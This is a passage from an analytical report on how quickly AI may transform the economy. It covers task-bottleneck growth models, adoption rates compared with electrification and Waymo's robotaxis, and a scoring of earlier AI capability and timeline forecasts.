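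The position of the remaining human steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose a process has nine steps of 20 minutes each, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each chain. By hand, the work takes 180 minutes. If AI can do the first four steps, it takes 115 minutes, but if AI can do only steps two, four, six and eight, it takes 160, because there are four chains to check instead of one. If AI can do everything except the fifth step, the work takes 50 minutes. Once AI can do the fifth step as well, the two chains become one and the work takes 15 minutes, which more than triples output.

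### The same models give slow growth and fast growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. It assumes that the economy needs every task and that plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. As machines take over tasks, people move into the rest. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a steady rate, even as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero. Growth explodes only if machines take over every task. If they take over all of research, income in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, though in practice some limit the model leaves out would prevent this.

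Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a similar model to American history. They count tasks that have always existed, such as tilling soil, and estimate that machines did 33% of them in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so people's share halved about every 40 years. With their preferred parameter values, each halving raises output per worker about 2.7-fold once investment has caught up. To double output every eight years, the first section's cut-off for a sudden change, machines would have to halve the remaining human work about every 11 years, three and a half times as fast as they have since 1950.

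Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the estimated rate for American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10%, close to the first section's cut-off, by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

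If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower scenario, though, the growth paths with and without this permanent bottleneck look the same for 75 years. Ordinary growth today is therefore very weak evidence about whether the last bottlenecks will disappear.

The historical data behind these projections is less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to measure past automation, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half as fast as this measurement, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The faster projection also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

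The history of computing is better evidence for bottlenecks. Jones points out in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near 2%. But most of that power went into tasks that computers could already do, so AI could have a larger effect if it takes over tasks that only people could do before.

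Bayesian Investor makes this objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), citing a version of the faster scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 but expecting at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), theahura reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will cover every human ability. That leaves out the order in which AI acquires those abilities, which strongly affects how sudden the change is.

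Suppose people still do half of a job. If four separate obstacles each keep AI from doing a tenth of the job, and one falls every four years, output rises fivefold over 16 years. If a single obstacle blocks all four tenths, the same rise happens at once when it falls. Work can also shift to AI suddenly when obstacles fall one at a time. If a task needs three abilities that AI lacks, AI may gain the first two without any visible effect on who does the task.

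### The case that they fall together

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI was held back in many occupations because it lacked one ability, learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. New employees become useful by learning how a workplace operates, noticing their own mistakes and improving over months. The language models Patel described did not improve with practice like this. Nearly all office jobs require this kind of learning, so a model capable of it might become useful in many of them at about the same time. Its copies could also share what each had learned faster than human colleagues can.

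It is hard to say how close AI is to learning on the job in late 2026, because the main measurements were not designed to test it. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that an agent gets better at a job by doing it. Some agents keep written notes, but notes can leave out much of what an experienced employee knows. A direct test would put an agent in one job for several months, without changing the underlying model, and measure whether it needed less correction by the end.

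Companies may also be able to work around the problem. The blogger theahura suggests paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next round of training. This could work well for common tasks, but companies would have to collect data for one occupation after another. The recordings would also teach the model how people usually do a job, not what a particular employer has learned about its customers. So this approach would probably spread the change over more years than continual learning would.

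Reliability may be a more important shared obstacle. Christian Catalini tells MIT Sloan that the cost of automation is falling quickly while the cost of human checking is barely changing. In the earlier example of a $60 task, checking took 15 minutes of an hour's work, so even a free, instant agent could raise output at most fourfold. That limit disappears once the agent is reliable enough to use unchecked, and a better general model can bring many occupations closer to that point.

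Jobs would not all reach this point at the same time, because the reliability they need depends on how serious mistakes are. But if the tasks are otherwise equally hard, the earlier estimate implies that jobs needing 99.9% success would follow those needing 90% by only two and a half to four years.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a guide for economists with the same title as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, summarises a more general account of such jumps by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. AI may do most of a workflow very well but be unable to automate it because it fails at one critical step. Mollick calls the lagging step a "reverse salient", a term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. When that step catches up, progress on the others suddenly becomes useful, so Mollick advises forecasters to watch bottlenecks instead of benchmarks.

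Clearing one lagging step can bring a large gain without removing the limit on the whole process. The jump in coding after Opus 4.5 looks like an example. Releases rose much less than coding did, probably because review and later work became the next bottleneck.

### If all office work fell at once

Jones and Tonetti's model gives an idea of how much a shared breakthrough could add to the economy. They consider a case in which AI makes all the labour people could do remotely at a computer infinitely productive. This is half of all paid labour and accounts for about a third of output.

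The result depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and assume that people whose work AI takes over do no other work. The last column applies their formula to the case where those people move into the remaining jobs, do them equally well, and share the existing machines.

| Elasticity | Output if nobody moves | Output if the freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
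| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

In Jones and Tonetti's main case, even infinitely productive office work would raise output by less than a fifth. If the freed workers moved to other work, the gain would be about 48%. Spread over eight years on top of ordinary 3% annual growth, that gain would bring output to nearly 1.9 times its starting level, just short of the first section's cut-off. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would pass the cut-off.

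The 48% figure is probably too high for the direct effect at an elasticity of 0.3, because half the workforce is unlikely to change jobs that smoothly. However, the calculation leaves out what infinitely productive researchers might invent. If they quickly designed robots that could do most physical work, they would also remove the next large bottleneck. Whether growth continued after the first jump would then depend on how fast people could build and test the robots.

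### The case that they fall one at a time

Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the "interstitial" work, which has no clear specification and may include deciding what to do next. His reason is that nobody can be sure AI will act reasonably in an entirely new situation.

A company can test an AI agent on 1,000 invoices, but it cannot measure the agent's success rate on a problem that has never come up. This is a good argument about reliability, but it also applies to new managers, and companies still hire them. AI should therefore be compared with the person who would otherwise make the decision.

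The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* adds a historical objection. Experts have tried to separate the tasks machines can do from those they can't, for instance by whether people can explain how they do a task or whether it requires social intelligence, but technology has shown "little respect" for such lines. It is therefore risky to assume that people will keep doing unspecified work, although these past failures don't show when AI will be able to do it.

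Interstitial work may also be a weaker argument for gradual change than it seems. Deciding what to do next is part of almost every office job, so most jobs keep a human bottleneck as long as AI is bad at it, but many could lose that bottleneck at the same time if AI becomes good at it. The research agents that abandoned promising ideas after weak tests were still far from good at it, though AI has improved on METR's tests of judgement over the past year.

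The case for separate bottlenecks is stronger outside the office. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Rewiring requires a machine that can work in cramped, unfamiliar spaces. A machine teaching kindergarten would also need parents' trust, and spectators may not want to watch robots play sport. One breakthrough is unlikely to remove all these obstacles.

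Physical work is also harder to speed up by adding copies of a model, because each robot has to be built, powered and maintained. Garicano recalls a failed 2018 forecast that robots would build houses. A single forecast is weak evidence about later robots, and theahura points out that a lot of capital is now going into robotics. But unlike software, even a capable robot design would have to be manufactured before it could affect construction.

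Legal obstacles can remain after the technical ones are removed. Kapoor and colleagues note resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI-enabled legal advice. Someone also has to be held responsible for a mistaken diagnosis or a collapsed bridge, even if AI makes such mistakes less often than people do. Legislators can settle such questions with a single law, but probably at different times in different countries and professions.

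Clinical trials have a different kind of limit, because part of the work is waiting. If discovering a drug takes five years and testing it takes ten, instant discovery would bring it to patients after ten years instead of fifteen. Companies could run many more trials at once, so the number of new drugs might eventually rise steeply, but the first of them would still take ten years.

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether this delay could shrink if simulations replaced some testing or regulators changed their procedures. Either change could shorten the wait a great deal for some drugs, but before anyone can rely on a simulation, researchers have to show that it predicts what happens in patients, which takes time.

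Sudden change in office work, followed by slower change elsewhere, therefore seems more likely than change everywhere at once or change spread evenly over decades. Office jobs share several bottlenecks, including checking work and deciding what to do next, so many of them could change within a few years of each other. Physical work, law and medicine have more separate obstacles, and a better model alone will not remove some of them.

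AI can cause harm before it has removed every bottleneck to growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain of steps delivers its full benefit only when every step works, so breaking one can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software might add little to growth but still help someone disable a financial system.

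## Estimating how fast organisations adopt AI

Even a bottleneck that AI could remove stays in place until organisations put the AI to use. The speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers gained little from the technology over the next two decades. The economist Daron Acemoglu gives this example in a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He blames company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and incompatible software. Unreliability probably mattered as well, because at 95% accuracy someone has to find and correct 15 mistakes in a 300-word page.

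Acemoglu expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years, for much the same reasons as Narayanan and Kapoor. Even with an average that low, a few occupations could still change suddenly.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path into four stages and argue that each has its own speed limit. The table follows Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

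| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Unreliability and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
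| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

Slow adoption also delays better products, because products improve through use. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down. AI may therefore have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm, and some firms will not want to share their data.

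Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is most limited in safety-critical work, where errors do so much harm that AI is worth using only if its success rate is close to 100%. They listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs.

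One of their examples shows why caution makes sense. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on what doctors already knew.

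However, safety limits aren't always in place before a technology spreads. Automated trading had spread through financial markets before the Flash Crash of 2010, which it is thought to have contributed to, and regulators tightened the rules only afterwards.

The limit also applies to particular tasks, not whole industries. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses US Census Bureau data to show that the share of health and social care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026. For all US businesses, it rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. These figures count any use, so a clinic that uses AI for billing counts as much as one that lets AI make diagnoses.

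### Electric factories

Electricity is the standard precedent for slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor draw on, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. They took about two more decades to reach half.

At first, many factory owners gained little from electricity because they replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. They had to redesign buildings, hire and train people differently, and give workers more autonomy. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, likewise attributes the long delay to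 the need to change whole systems.

The history of electricity is better evidence that a technology's benefits can be long delayed than that they arrive evenly. Much of the benefit came in the 1920s, when productivity in American manufacturing grew unusually fast, so someone who had judged electricity by its first 35 years would have badly underestimated its effect over the next ten.

The newsletter Slow Boring objects that economists rely too much on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution began and too little on the rest of history. A handful of technologies is a small sample, but the objection includes no other adoption rate for forecasters to use, so data on AI itself are a better check.

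### Waymo's wait for reliability

Self-driving cars show how long adoption can take when it has to wait for reliability. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American road safety institute IIHS. So it took 15 years to get from a convincing demonstration to a public service in one city.

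One reason for the delay is that rare failures are hard to measure. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. Even with no such crashes, a company's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles (3/0.21) to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than people. A comparison that Waymo's researchers published in 2024 covered only 7.1 million miles. Because Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting cars on the road, it could not responsibly start with many of them.

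By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries, where average human drivers would have had about 58. There were also 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. This second comparison assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%.

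The IIHS study found a smaller improvement. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers overall. It had 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The study used mileage that Waymo supplied, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver.

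People still help Waymo's cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about four stops for remote assistance per 100 rides. Waymo did not have to build a car that can handle every situation alone, because its cars can usually get help when they need it, much like the office agent described earlier that flags its doubtful results.

### What happened after the threshold

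Waymo's expansion sped up once the service worked. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, and was in 15 US cities by October 2026. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, which works out to a doubling every five months.

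Growth then slowed. Waymo had just over 400,000 weekly rides in February 2026, whereas eWeek had thought it would probably reach a million by early that year if it kept up its earlier pace. Since the previous April, rides had grown at a rate that would double them every 15 months. In California, weekly rides in September 2026 were 50% higher than a year earlier, a rate that would double them in about 20 months.

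The mileage figures show the same pattern. The totals in the table come from EVMagz, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) and two updates from Waymo, including Waymo (2026).

| Period | Driverless miles at the end of the period | Average miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| To June 2025 | 96 million | – |
| July to September 2025 | 127 million | 2.4 million |
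| October 2025 to March 2026 | 220 million | 3.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 271 million | 3.9 million |

The last row probably understates Waymo's growth, because the total covers only five metropolitan areas and leaves out newer ones. Waymo had also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

Other limits now matter more than safety. In California, Waymo drove 47.9% of its miles without a passenger between July and September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, possibly because it added cars faster than it found riders. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October to keep expanding.

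Waymo still accounts for a very small part of road traffic. People drove about 222 billion miles in the places and years that IIHS studied, or roughly 55 billion a year. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's share would be about 0.4%. Reaching half would take seven more doublings, or roughly 9 to 12 years at 15 to 20 months each, assuming growth doesn't slow further. That is much faster than electric motors spread, but still gradual by the first section's standards.

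AI's reliability should be easier to test in office work than in driving. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, a company would need to check about 3,000 tasks and find no failures. At 15 minutes per check, that is 750 hours, or about two weeks for a team of ten. The company might have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model, so rapid improvement could make companies slower to trust agents. Even so, the slow progress of self-driving cars is a poor reason to expect adoption to take 15 years in every occupation.

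### How many firms use AI, and how much

Published adoption rates vary widely because surveys count different things. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's survey results by firm size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

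| What the survey measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks, October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with at least 250 staff that did so, October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Firms that actively use AI, in four countries | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Executives' average use of AI | 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Executives who report no effect on jobs or productivity over three years | About 90% | Yotzov and colleagues |

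The Census figures are the best guide to the pace, because the bureau repeats the survey every two weeks. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in under 11 months is about 0.5 log odds a year. The bureau asked a narrower question before November 2025, so the two series are not directly comparable. But *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the older series at 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, which is also about 0.5 log odds a year. The share of firms using AI has risen steadily, with no visible acceleration after the jump in coding ability in late 2025.

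If that pace continues, half of US businesses will use AI by about the end of 2028. Electric motors went from under 5% of factory power to half at about 0.15 log odds a year, so AI is spreading roughly three times as fast. But this comparison exaggerates AI's relative speed, because a business counts as an AI user if one employee drafted an email with it, while the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that motors supplied.

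Hours of use are a closer equivalent. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week uses it for about 4% of their working time. If that share rose by 0.5 log odds a year, it would reach 50% in about 2032. At electricity's pace, it would take until about 2048. Both dates are rough, because executives are not typical workers and using AI for an hour is not the same as handing over an hour's work.

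Low use also explains why the gains have been hard to see. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The resulting rise in productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. If people used AI for 4% of work hours, the gain would be about 1%. The executives expect a similar gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

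Spending is growing faster than the number of users. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's capital spending rose from $24 billion to $51.4 billion. Existing customers are probably using much more AI, but other AI companies also rent computing from Google, so not all of this growth reflects use by ordinary firms.

Few firms seem to have reorganised their work around AI. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of Census research, reports that two thirds of the firms using AI use it mainly to help employees with their existing tasks. These firms are at the same stage as factory owners who had bought electric motors but kept the old shafts and belts.

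### Jobs outside software

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University. Using records from the payroll company ADP, they found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The most exposed occupations include customer service and software development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, describes a dashboard that tracks the same kind of payroll data.

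In surveys, few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. These percentages may refer only to firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change in the earlier survey, when only about 5% of firms were using it. In that case, AI had changed the number of jobs at fewer than 1% of all firms by early 2026.

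Both findings could be right. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment removes only 1.3% of its jobs. A manager who hires seven graduates instead of eight may not recognise this as an effect of AI. The payroll data can detect such a change but are less good at showing its cause, since companies also hire fewer beginners when they expect weak sales or have previously hired too many people.

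Neither result suggests sudden change so far. A 13% fall over almost three years in one age group is serious for the people looking for those jobs, but it is a much smaller change than AI taking over half the work of an occupation in two years. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Most of this evidence predates the spring of 2026, so we can learn little from it about the newest agents.

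### Ways round the limits

Critics of the case for slow diffusion argue that AI can avoid many of the delays that held back electricity. Their simplest argument is that people already own the phones and computers they need to use AI. This does let people start quickly. Two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive and that people may have used it for more hours. The figure of 1.5 hours a week supports them, so the rapid uptake doesn't show that people will soon rely on AI.

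A more ambitious claim is that AI can help install itself. An agent could read a company's documents, connect its old software and write instructions for the staff. Coding agents already do some of the technical work, but that removes only part of the delay, because an agent can't read knowledge that nobody has written down and managers still have to agree on who will do what. There is little direct evidence on how much time AI saves in this process. A useful measure would be the time between a company buying an agent and first letting it do daily work unsupervised.

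The argument for fast adoption with the best evidence is that companies can sell AI as a finished service. Waymo's passengers can order a ride without learning about AI or reorganising their lives, because Waymo handles the cars, the remote staff and the responsibility for accidents. This made it possible for rides to increase 25-fold in two years. An accounting firm could sell completed tax returns in the same way, without having to buy a fleet of cars. But the seller would have to pay for mistakes, so it would need the AI to be as reliable as customers would need it to be if they used it themselves.

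New firms can also be built around AI from the start, as new factories were built around electric motors. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, which fits this argument. But they also find that more productive firms use it more, and many of those are established companies. Nobody has yet shown that firms built around AI are displacing large numbers of other firms.

How quickly aggressive adopters of AI could change a market depends on how fast they grow. Suppose they start with 1% of the market. Relative to their competitors, they would need about 17 years to reach half the market if they grew 30% a year, and fewer than seven if they doubled in size each year. The AI Futures Project is right that these firms can set the pace of adoption, but they have to grow very fast to change a whole market within a few years.

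### Whether to keep the limits

How fast AI spreads also depends on what governments allow. Acemoglu and Gans debated this in October 2026, in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu argues that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that are more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as "walls on use", which would keep AI in safe areas. Acemoglu also wants democratic institutions, rather than experts and companies, to decide the direction of AI.

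Gans replies that such walls would discourage experiments and leave the rest to a few organisations. People would not have discovered many of today's uses if governments had taken this approach from the start. Gans would rather deal with the harms as they appear, as societies do with people's mistakes.

This disagreement matters for a forecast because strict walls would make AI adoption in much more of the economy resemble adoption in safety-critical work. Gans's approach would let uses spread sooner, but a serious accident could then bring sudden restrictions, as the Flash Crash did in financial markets.

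Waymo's experience suggests that regulators can allow an AI system to spread in stages. They let Waymo operate in a limited area, required it to report crashes and later allowed it to expand. In August 2026, California approved an expansion that brought the permitted area to 18 counties. Starting small let Waymo gather evidence on real roads without exposing the whole country to an untested system. This approach depends on regulators being able to follow the results, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the present system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

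## Checking the record of earlier forecasts

Both camps have made dated forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed to check them against what happened. Forecasts about capability are best scored separately from forecasts about effects on the world, because many forecasters have been right about one and wrong about the other.

### Capability came early

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

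Many other forecasts missed in a similar way, so this one was probably not just bad luck. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of the results.

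| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
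| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, even though they were higher than most. The 2054 forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and it was off by about 28 years. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

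Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if every percentage point represented the same amount of progress. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20% (about 0.7 and 0.8 in log odds), and much larger than a rise from 10% to 12% (about 0.2).

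The first mistake affects how much we can conclude from the misses, because most of the measures in the table depended on whether the faster trend continued. Six misses in the same direction are therefore closer to one surprise than to six. They are a good reason not to expect a return to the older trend, but weaker evidence that today's forecasts are too slow, because Todd and others have since adopted the faster trend.

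### Forecasts that were too fast

Elon Musk said that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected autonomous agents to enter the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by January 2026, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) points out.

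AI Forecast Ledger counts all three as misses, along with a forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about the Olympiad gold came true. The site covers the most prominent predictions, so its record is a poor guide to forecasters in general. Still, the one success was about an exam, while three of the four misses were about work that AI would take over.

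Amodei's forecast was at most about nine months early for Anthropic, where Claude was writing over 90% of the code in September 2026. Todd suggests that when a company leader says six months, people should expect six to 18 months. That range fits Anthropic but not the rest of the industry, since Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub in early 2026.

Careful forecasters have also erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. On that view, models might have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes, and models passed eight hours about six months later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by March 2026 Greenblatt's expectations were too low. For software tasks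 that are easy to check, Greenblatt had expected time horizons about four times as long as METR's but now put them at about 20 times, a fivefold difference that equals about eight months of progress at the current pace.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how a forecaster can overcorrect. In January, the median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" in March and guessed over 100 hours instead. But in November, METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours, which would grow to about 33 by the end of the year at the current pace.

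The January forecast may therefore turn out to be close and the March one three times too high. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to new, harder tasks, while Cotra's guess was about tasks like the old ones. Still, Cotra raised the forecast at least fourfold largely because of one model, whose horizon METR could measure only very roughly.

Revenue forecasts have also been both too high and too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be too high. OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

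Anthropic's prominent forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Anthropic describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what would count as the prediction coming true and judged that outcome unlikely.

### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. When the scenario came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because delays could be very long. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explains in an AXRP interview, *50* (2026), that the dates had been close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

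In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. Individual measures varied widely around these averages. The leading company's revenue was ahead, at around $65 billion a year in September 2026 compared with a predicted $38 billion. But in February, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as predicted.

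The team's dates moved later and then earlier. The table uses three of its milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would rather keep than its whole research staff, even compared with the best human researchers in the world. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

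| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland: 2031 |
| November 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland: 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
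| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All six authors: probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change in April mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. They also found Opus 4.6 so impressive that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

The change in November was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the forecasters took to mean that overall AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. A model fitted to the *AI 2027* scenario reaches that speed in about April 2027, so on this measure reality had gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating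 AI will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they will be harder to score if somebody does.

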